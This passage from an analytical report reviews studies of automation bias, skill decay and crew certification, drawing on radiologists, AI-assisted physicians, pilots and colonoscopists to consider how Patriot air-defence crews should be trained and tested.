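Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

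| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but still got most of those cases wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a test without wrong suggestions would have shown almost none of the experts' advantage. The researchers invented the AI product, and its error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same in a clinic.

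Over-trust seems to cause errors partly because people look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked a mammogram as clear. The radiologists also gave those cases less visual attention.

Tutors show a similar pattern. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions where an AI supplied the wrong label. The tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 76%. Some people in both groups would have been wrong without the AI, but people who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer errors on these questions. When the AI gave written reasoning for its wrong answer, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the public. This suggests that a plausible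 explanation can remove an expert's advantage, but a non-significant difference in one experiment is weak evidence.

Doctors in one trial over-trusted AI even after being trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the recommendations contained errors, the loss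 on the affected cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse, so it cannot show that the course was useless. But over-trust was clearly still a large problem after 20 hours of instruction.

### Whether knowing more about AI helps

The largest study with a military theme, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few visual features, practised on five, and then identified ten more under time pressure with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered a recommendation, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they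 described the adviser as extensively tested or still under test.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their interpretation, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts find a balance.

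If this is right, a short course could do harm by taking operators from ignorance to the peak of the curve. But the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people had better judgement or were just more stubborn. There is also little data at the high-knowledge end of the curve, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

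An analysis in Horowitz and Kahn's appendix is more relevant to discrimination. It includes only people who had done badly in practice, and only changes that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among those with little background in AI, about half of these changes were improvements, as expected from chance, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. The people with the most background were therefore able to discriminate, at least when they were unsure of themselves.

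In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion, and that the two may need separate remedies.

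The difference in automation bias between the groups looks solid. It remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people had done in practice and for their background in AI. The cause is less clear. West Point selects its students, the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and no one was randomly assigned to a military education. The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

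The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to accept. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds in total, and an AI gave advice in about 44% of all rounds, which suggests roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The comparison uses 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of these, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected right advice. This would explain why the figure is so high. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they can hardly have kept a wrong answer against right advice in 44% of trials. The two faults may well need separate remedies, as the arithmetic of *h* and *f* implies, but this comparison is weak evidence for that.

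The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still under test (4.6%). The young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in real life, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, regardless of how they described the adviser.

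### Warnings and case-by-case cues

General instruction may do more than the 2010 review suggested. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warning people about an AI's errors and biases made them less likely to adopt those biases. Such warnings are easy to give and worth giving, but a warning that applies equally to every recommendation doesn't help people decide which ones to reject.

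Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of three other language models' verdicts. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher in diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

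The trial does not separate the effect of the overall figure from that of the lights. The lights probably had more effect because they pointed to particular cases, much as the crew in the invented example knew which 50 tracks to worry about. But an operator who relies on the lights may over-trust them too, and if several models fail on the same cases, a light will be green when it should be red.

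### Experience of specific failures

A good reply to the objection that experience does not cure over-trust is that the radiologists had years of experience with mammograms but none with the errors of the system advising them. That system was fictional and had just been right ten times in a row. Someone who has watched a particular machine fail might behave differently.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could also check the underlying readings themselves.

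The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. All the students then took a 100-minute test in which the aid handled the first nine faults correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

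This is a large effect for so little training, and students in both groups had heard the same warning. But the groups were so small that 18% is only two people.

The aid again gave no alert at the thirteenth fault, and the two groups missed it at similar rates, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others. The warned students had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two failures in training. On a real weapon, that first failure may be a shootdown, which is a strong reason to let crews experience it in a simulator.

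At the last fault, the aid correctly raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it and ordered the wrong repair, and the type of training they had received made no difference. Students who had practised with missed alarms had learned to watch only for missed alarms. Training with wrong diagnoses had a similarly narrow effect in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they monitored the system no more closely than before when the aid was silent.

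This result partly supports Hawley. The students changed their behaviour towards the function that had failed but kept relying on the rest of the aid, which is roughly what calibrated trust requires. They did not come to distrust the whole aid, as the suspicious crew does. The result is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about simple practice, because ordinary practice with a reliable machine mostly consists of watching it work.

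But this specificity limits what any one exercise can achieve. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. If Riggs's account of Karbala is right, even this may not be enough, because the crews there had already seen the same function fail, but in a different way.

Checking more readings does not guarantee that people will catch the aid's mistake either. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it, so thoroughness helped. Yet about a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had called up every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute such errors to people discounting evidence that contradicts the machine, or looking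 at it without taking it in. The crew that shot down the Tornado made a similar mistake when they misread its silence, so trainers have to teach crews how to weigh evidence as well as when to look for it.

The students in the spacecraft experiment took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts. People also learn more readily from a machine that fails in two of ten cases than from one that fails once a year. Bahner and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong diagnoses but did not report how often they rejected right ones, so their results bear on *h* but not *f*. An air defence commander would want both numbers before deciding that a crew had learned to judge the machine, because in the invented example the crew that lets 196 real threats through catches as many errors as the skilled crew.

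## Skill retention: skills lost, and skills never learned

Unlike the students in the spacecraft experiment, a Patriot crew may have to use its training months or years later, after long shifts in which the computer did nearly all the work. An operator who then misreads a track may have lost the necessary skill or never learned it.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use or practice. An operator who could once judge from speed, height and angle of descent whether a track was a missile will lose some of that ability during eight months in a desk job. A refresher course can build on what remains.

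Suppose the same operator instead spends those eight months at the console, in a crew that lets the computer label every track. The skill may fade just as much. Researchers call this deskilling, the decay of a skill because a machine does the work. It is harder to spot because the operator's record shows eight months of recent experience.

A newer operator, who has always had the computer's labels, may never have learned to classify a track unaided. This is non-acquisition, and a refresher won't fix it because the operator has no earlier skill to restore. Operators who lost the skill and operators who never learned it might get the same poor score on a test, and only a record of earlier scores would show which of them had once done better.

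### Bainbridge's argument

Long before Patriot's accidents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation produces these problems. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes designers who think operators are unreliable and so automate as much as they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. They therefore do the rare, hard work that remains once the frequent, easy work is automated.

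But operators also got their practice from the frequent work. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge adds that such knowledge develops only when people use it and find out whether they were right, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

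Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than routine operation, because something has usually gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an operator who must suddenly take over from a computer has to act without it.

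Limiting the operator to monitoring doesn't avoid the difficulty. Even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the job no longer gives them practice in making that judgement.

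Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack manual skills. The people who supervised the first automated plants had previously run them by hand, and she suspected that the plants still depended on those skills. Something similar may have happened in air defence, where soldiers who had worked on the more manual Hawk could bring experience to Patriot that later recruits lacked. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

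Bainbridge argues carefully but offers few measurements. Her most doubtful assumption is that supervising a machine gives no practice in the work. An operator who follows the computer closely and predicts what it should do next is rehearsing the skill, and Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience. How much skill operators lose should therefore depend on how often they have to intervene and what they do the rest of the time.

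The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experts make decisions, has argued similarly that computers which filter information for their users can block expertise in three ways. Experts can lose their skills because they no longer see the raw evidence they used to work from. Newcomers can learn more slowly because they see conclusions without the cues behind them. And people can pick up bad habits that they must later unlearn, such as waiting for the computer to point something out. In Klein's account, filtering can therefore leave a new operator worse prepared than one who has only had too little practice.

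### How fast unused skills fade

Most research on skill retention does not involve automation. Researchers train people on a task, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 such results, covering 8,719 people. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a normal curve, the typical person did worse on the later test than about 83% of people had done at the end of training.

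People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical tasks (0.75). They also lost more on tasks scored for accuracy (1.00) than on tasks scored for speed (0.32). Both comparisons are discouraging for air defence, because judging a track is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters greatly.

These results are less useful for estimating how fast a crew's skill fades. Arthur and colleagues' summary puts the loss after more than a year at 1.4 standard deviations, but their detailed results give about 1.27, based on only three results with 275 people. People who took the second test one to three months after training had lost less (0.65) than people who took it within a week (1.01). Going longer without practice doesn't restore skills, so the studies with longer gaps must have differed in other ways, probably in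 the tasks they used. Most of the results also came from laboratories.

A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gives a better estimate of how fast people lose skills, based on 457 reports on skills that involve movement. When people did not use a skill, their accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month and their speed by 0.06. They lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

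Tatel (2023) analyzed much the same data in an earlier dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. On tasks scored for accuracy, it estimates that someone of average skill at the end of training would fall to the 16th percentile of the group's end-of-training scores after 9 to 12 months without practice.

The true loss may be larger. Nearly half of the gaps that Tatel studied lasted a week or less, so the estimates for long gaps rest on less data. Many researchers had also averaged several attempts on the later test. People do badly on the first attempt and then improve quickly, so the average understates the initial loss, which matters for a missile crew that may get only one attempt.

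It is uncertain how well these rates apply to judging a track. Tatel excluded tasks without a physical component, and the 1998 results suggest that cognitive skills fade faster. But he found that people retained complex and realistic tasks better than simple laboratory ones, which suggests that skill at judging a track might fade more slowly.

In the 1980s, the US Army Research Institute developed a questionnaire to predict how well soldiers would retain individual tasks. Trainers answer questions about a task, such as how many steps it has, how much a soldier must remember, and whether a checklist is available. Their answers produce an estimate of how many soldiers could still do the task after a given number of months. The method suits fixed procedures, such as assembling a weapon, so it could help a battery decide when to repeat its launcher drills. It is unlikely to reveal when a crew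 has lost the judgement needed to read an ambiguous track, because that task has no fixed list of steps.

### Airline pilots

Pilots are a better guide to deskilling because they fly constantly while computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They took away different parts of the automation and graded how the pilots performed.

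The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When they flew an arrival without either, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and strayed from the assigned altitude five times in 48. They did worse in the hectic climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flying conditions.

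The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Six of the 16 flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Nearly all the pilots could still tune in a radio beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

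The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed a problem, but many did not work out what it was. When the altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times.

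The Patriot crews at Karbala may have had the same trouble, since they knew about false tracks in general but did not recognise this one.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, supervision would preserve skill only in people who stay mentally involved, which would answer the doubt about Bainbridge's argument. But these pilots may simply have been less attentive during the test.

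The study's bigger limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so it shows what they could not do but not how much skill they had lost. In an older experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. Casner and colleagues report that those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost a significant part of the thinking that instrument flight requires. Both studies found the same split, which makes it more likely that the airline pilots had lost skills they once had.

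### Doctors who worked with AI

More recently, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the same group of doctors before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on colonoscopy video. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The study included only examinations done without the AI.

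According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was about six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

If AI caused this fall, a likely explanation is that the doctors searched less actively because they were used to the computer marking things for them. They had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like, since three months is a short time to lose such well-practised knowledge. Searching less actively would be one of Klein's bad habits, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

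But AI may not have caused it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients seen before and after AI was introduced were different people. Replying to several critical letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for better trials to test whether the effect was real.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report the closest thing to a replication. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure related but not identical to the Polish one.

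The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before.

The case that AI deskills experienced colonoscopists is weak for now, though the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. A fall of 31%, the Polish estimate, therefore looks unlikely in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

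Neither study shows whether doctors who train with AI fail to learn the skill in the first place. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A study of this question would have to follow doctors who had the AI from their first day of training and compare them with doctors who learned without it.

### What carries over to weapon crews

The contrast between manual and thinking skills probably carries over to operators of automated military systems. It appears in pilots who had stopped flying, in pilots who flew with automation and in the 1998 meta-analysis. A Patriot operator's job involves little physical skill. Most of it is keeping track of a situation, noticing that something does not fit and working out why, the same tasks the airline pilots had trouble with.

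The 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues studied had all trained extensively in flying without an autopilot, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold for people who never mastered the basics. The serving Patriot crew members whom Drzymala and colleagues studied did not start with comparable manual training. They had only a few years' experience with the system, which has always classified tracks automatically. In such a crew, skills never learned are a more likely problem than skills lost.

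The Army could find out at fairly low cost whether operators lose this skill or never learn it, by testing them on recorded tracks without the computer's labels at the end of their initial course, and again after six months and a year on duty. Poor results on the first test would mean the course had not taught the skill, while good results followed by a decline would mean operators were losing it on duty.

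Patriot crews may also get less feedback than pilots or doctors. A pilot who drifts off altitude gets an alert, and a colonoscopist who removes a growth can learn from the laboratory what it was. But an operator who accepts the label on a distant track may never find out whether it was right. By Bainbridge's reasoning, even an operator who pays close attention could spend years on such duty without learning much.

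Automation is only one reason that crews lack practice. Air defence units seldom fire at anything, so a crew that ran every step by hand would still get few real engagements. Hawley and colleagues argue that automation impairs skill when it is poorly implemented and training is inadequate, but not by itself.

Some recent warnings about skill loss are less careful. Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argues in a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times that people who only approve a machine's actions lose the skill to supervise it. His main example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave six patients overdoses. Its operators had become so used to meaningless error messages that they restarted treatment without thinking. This is a good example of people learning to ignore error messages, but it isn't evidence that they had lost a skill, because they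 might have done the same when they were best trained.

### Slowing the loss

One way to make a skill last is overlearning, or continuing to practise after first getting it right. A crew that needs ten attempts to perform a launcher procedure without a mistake might then do another five or ten. Earlier reviewers thought overlearning mattered more for retention than anything else, and one study found that soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less. The benefit was small in Arthur and colleagues' data, but only 30 of their 178 results included the amount of overlearning, and those amounts varied little.

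Overlearning suits actions that never change, such as ordering a missile to destroy itself. Bainbridge recommends overlearned responses as a way to gain time in a fast emergency. Overlearning could do harm where the task needs judgement, because a crew that repeats the same engagement until it can respond without thinking has learned a rote drill, which the Army's board of inquiry complained about.

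To keep their judgement, operators need spaced and varied practice. Hoffman and Feltovich (2010), in *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention*, a review for the US Air Force, conclude that people remember longer if they spread their practice out over time, and retain more if they never practise the same task twice in a row. A crew with 12 hours a year for refresher training should therefore do better with an hour a month than with two days every spring, and each hour should mix missiles, friendly aircraft and false tracks.

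Mixed practice is harder, and people may do worse during the session even though they remember more later. An instructor who judges methods by end-of-day scores could easily choose the wrong one.

Tatel also found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had a chance to perform the task during the gap, even if only in an earlier test. In the 1998 analysis, people lost more than twice as much when the later test took place in a different setting from the training, though only four results involved a change of setting. So crews should probably practise at the console, with the noise and time pressure they can expect on duty.

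Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach how a process basically behaves, but that fast reactions need a realistic one and faults that develop over time need one with a moving display. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended using simulators to teach general strategies for solving problems. She also pointed out that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

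The retention figures give a rough idea of how often to refresh a skill. Suppose a commander will accept the loss of a fifth of what a crew gained in training. If half the gain in accuracy disappears in 6.5 months, and the decline is steady, as Tatel found, a fifth disappears in about 2.6 months. The crew would then need to refresh its console procedures about every eleven weeks. Judgement probably needs more frequent practice, since cognitive skills seem to fade faster. Here is an invented schedule along these lines:

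| How often | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| Every week | Each operator classifies ten recorded tracks before seeing the computer's label, then learns what each object really was |
| Every month | The crew spends an hour in the simulator on a mixed set of engagements, with the computer right in most of them |
| Every eleven weeks | The crew repeats emergency procedures at the console until they are correct, then several more times |
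| Every six months | The crew takes an unannounced test on new cases, and the instructor scores the first attempt separately |
| After a month or more away | The operator takes a short test before returning to duty |

Nobody has tested this schedule, and the intervals are only a starting point. A battery should adjust them according to its own first-attempt scores. If crews do as well on the six-monthly test as they did after training, the battery can lengthen the intervals. If crews do much worse, it should shorten the intervals or find out whether those crews ever had the skill.

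The weekly exercise is a version of Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short time each shift. A crew on duty can't safely do that with a live missile system, but it can work through recorded tracks. But Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple refreshers often failed to restore forgotten procedures. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines also did no better than the others in Casner and colleagues' simulator, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures. Choosing and building better cases is a separate problem from deciding how often to repeat them.

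### Skills that crews can afford to lose

All this practice takes time, and some lost skills may not be worth recovering. In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that the Polish study's result is no reason to retreat from AI, and describe what happened to the doctors as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for adenomas may inspect hidden parts of the bowel more thoroughly. They compare this with what happened after calculators and autopilots were introduced.

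The objection is sound but limited. Nobody thinks Patriot operators should learn to guide an interceptor by hand. But van de Sande and colleagues add that reallocation becomes unsafe if an institution doesn't preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule work or simulation with the AI switched off.

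Their condition suggests a test for any skill. If the machine stopped doing the task, or did it wrongly, in the middle of an engagement, a person with the skill might or might not be able to change the outcome in the time available. If they could not, the crew can stop practising the skill. If they could, the crew has to keep practising it unless another safeguard would catch the problem just as reliably or the crew would have enough warning to relearn the skill.

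Steering an interceptor fails this test because no human could do it fast enough. Checking whether a track's speed fits its label passes, since it takes only seconds and, according to one account of the Karbala shootdown, would have shown that the supposed missile was an aircraft. Setting up an old piece of equipment may not be worth regular practice if a unit would have weeks of notice before using it.

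By the same test, the airline pilots' weakness in recognising a false altimeter reading matters a great deal, because the automation may be using the same false reading and the pilots have only moments to respond. Their weakness in navigating by radio beacon may matter little if the airline's flight computers have good backups.

Some manual skills are also useful indirectly. Plotting a few tracks by hand might teach an operator how a descending jet differs from a missile, and so what to look for on the screen, even though hand plotting would be impractical in an air battle. Trainers should check whether operators who have learned to plot by hand catch more of the computer's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers. If they don't, the time is better spent on something else.

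## Certification and competence: what a qualified crew has shown

The Army certifies a Patriot crew as fit for duty, usually after set tests. It does not judge the crew by counting how many of the computer's errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject. A driving licence works the same way. An examiner watches half an hour of driving on ordinary roads and infers how the driver will manage for years, including on ice, which the test probably did not cover.

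A certificate shows that a crew did specific tasks to a set standard on a particular day. Psychologists use "validity" to mean how well test results predict performance on the job. A strict and fair test can have low validity if it leaves out the part of the job where people fail.

### How the Army certifies a crew

Patriot crews work through gunnery tables, a graded series of exercises numbered I to XII. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes how the training system worked between 2014 and 2016. Basic gunnery covers the first four tables, and Table VIII is the qualifying exercise for intermediate gunnery. A battery's crews should also be certified on Table XII. A parallel scale for individual skills keeps soldiers from attempting air battle tasks beyond their level. New warrant officers, technical specialists promoted from the enlisted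 ranks, take a 35-week course and need at least 80% on every exam.

A battery needs at least two certified crews to maintain its readiness, so a commander has a reason to want crews certified quickly.

Before a unit deploys, a team from a higher headquarters evaluates it for up to two weeks. Crews fight three or four simulated air battles a day, each 20 to 45 minutes long, against the missiles and aircraft they might meet at their destination. Observers listen to the radio traffic, assess each crew and go over its mistakes afterwards. They also ask the simulator's operators to add surprises at short notice.

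The certification test is demanding, but researchers who watched two of these events saw little decision-making in them. Situations that required a decision beyond what to do first came up once or twice a day, or in about every other battle. When a crew did badly, the evaluators reran the same scenario or a very similar one, and the crew tended to repeat the steps it had used before. The goal was for crews to do the task correctly, whether or not they understood why it was correct.

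The Army's format for training requirements encourages this. Each requirement specifies a task, the conditions under which a soldier performs it, and the standard for passing. An invented example is "bring a launcher from standby to ready" (task), "at a working console, on the officer's order" (conditions), "within 15 seconds and without error" (standard). The format suits jobs such as packing up a battery and setting it up elsewhere, where the steps come in a fixed order and an evaluator with a stopwatch and a checklist can see everything that matters.

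Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, trace the problem to the analysis that comes before a course. Army analysts break a mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks and the tasks into steps, then design the training around the tasks. This method identifies which tasks crew members must coordinate, but not how they do so. It also tends to poorly define mental work that depends on context, such as keeping track of the air picture. Anything the analysis misses is unlikely to appear in the course or the exam.

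### Passing every task and losing the air battle

Hawley and colleagues argue that a trainee could meet each task standard in turn and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle. One reason is that tasks interact. In Hawley's later account, the battery at Karbala correctly performed the simple task of returning its launchers to ready, and testing that task alone would not have revealed the danger of doing it in automatic mode.

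Crews also have to do several tasks at once. A crew might pass separate tests in checking a track's speed, sending an electronic challenge, querying the battalion and engaging a missile. Then, in an air battle, two real missiles appear while a third track, also labelled a missile, descends towards a friendly airfield without answering the challenge. If the officer spends 20 seconds on the radio asking about the third track, the assistant has to deal with the two missiles alone. Both may do everything they learned and still lose an aircraft or a defended site, because they never agreed who would watch which track.

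A crew may also have several good ways to handle the same situation. With that third track, one crew might query a neighbouring battery, another might check the speed, and another might wait to see whether the path changes. An evaluator who grades crews against a fixed sequence of steps could fail one that saved the aircraft by taking different steps.

Evaluators could mark the decision instead, but they would have to agree on what a good decision is. The Patriot experts in the 2014–2016 research rarely agreed on every aspect of critical thinking in an air battle. This makes judgement hard to certify, and may be partly why evaluators fall back on procedures, which have agreed answers. Evaluators can partly solve this by using scenarios whose designer knows what each object is. Experts could then agree on whether a crew fired at a friendly jet, even if they disagreed about how it should have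 reasoned. Since a crew can be right by luck, the evaluator would need many such cases.

An overall pass mark can hide poor judgement. Suppose an exam has 100 items, of which 95 test procedures and five test decisions about ambiguous tracks. A crew that gets every procedure right and every decision wrong scores 95%, well above an 80% pass mark. Scoring the two kinds of item separately and requiring a pass in both would prevent this.

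Scenarios also lose their training value with repetition. Hawley and colleagues estimate that this happens after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise the scenario and begin to "game" it. They give no data for this number, which presumably depends on how memorable the scenario is. Examiners can compare crews' scores if they give every crew the same scenario, but later crews then hear the answers from earlier ones. If each crew gets a new scenario instead, a low score may only mean that the scenario was hard. Examiners therefore need a large stock of scenarios of known difficulty, which is expensive to build. Rerunning a failed scenario until the crew passes costs less, but the eventual pass is little evidence of how the crew would handle a different one.

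### How long it takes to qualify

In 2006, Hawley and colleagues compared how long people trained before they could work on their own as Patriot operators or as en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports.

| Job | Courses | Time in the unit or on the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 4 months | As little as 4 months | About 8 months |
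| US Patriot control assistant | 19 weeks | As little as 4 months | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | 15 months | At least 16 months | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 4 months | 2 to 3 years | 28 to 40 months |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from people who knew the system. By these estimates, the Israelis and the air traffic controllers spent more than three times as long preparing as the American crews did.

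The gap is less striking for the enlisted assistants. The Israeli total covers two jobs, because an Israeli control officer first serves as an assistant and then goes through officer training. An Israeli soldier could become a senior assistant, probably the closest match to the American assistant, in 10 to 18 months. The American figure is nine months, one month less than the low end of that range.

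The content of the assistants' training differed more. Israeli operators trained only for the air battle, and their two assistant courses lasted six months in total. More than half of the American assistant's course covered maintenance, leaving less than ten weeks for the air battle. An Israeli officer in charge of an engagement had also already worked as an assistant, and on alert served in a crew of three officers.

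The comparison with air traffic control is looser, because an apprentice controller handles real traffic every day beside a mentor, while a Patriot crew may wait years for a real engagement. A controller therefore probably learns much more in a year of apprenticeship than an operator does in a year with a Patriot unit. Hawley and colleagues accept that neither organisation necessarily has the right answer, and they offer no evidence that Israeli crews judged tracks better than American ones.

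In arguing for longer training, Hawley and colleagues also rely on a benchmark from the psychologist Donald Norman, who wrote that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. Hawley and colleagues say the figure depends on how one defines an expert, but they later refer to a "5,000 hour rule" that the Army cannot avoid.

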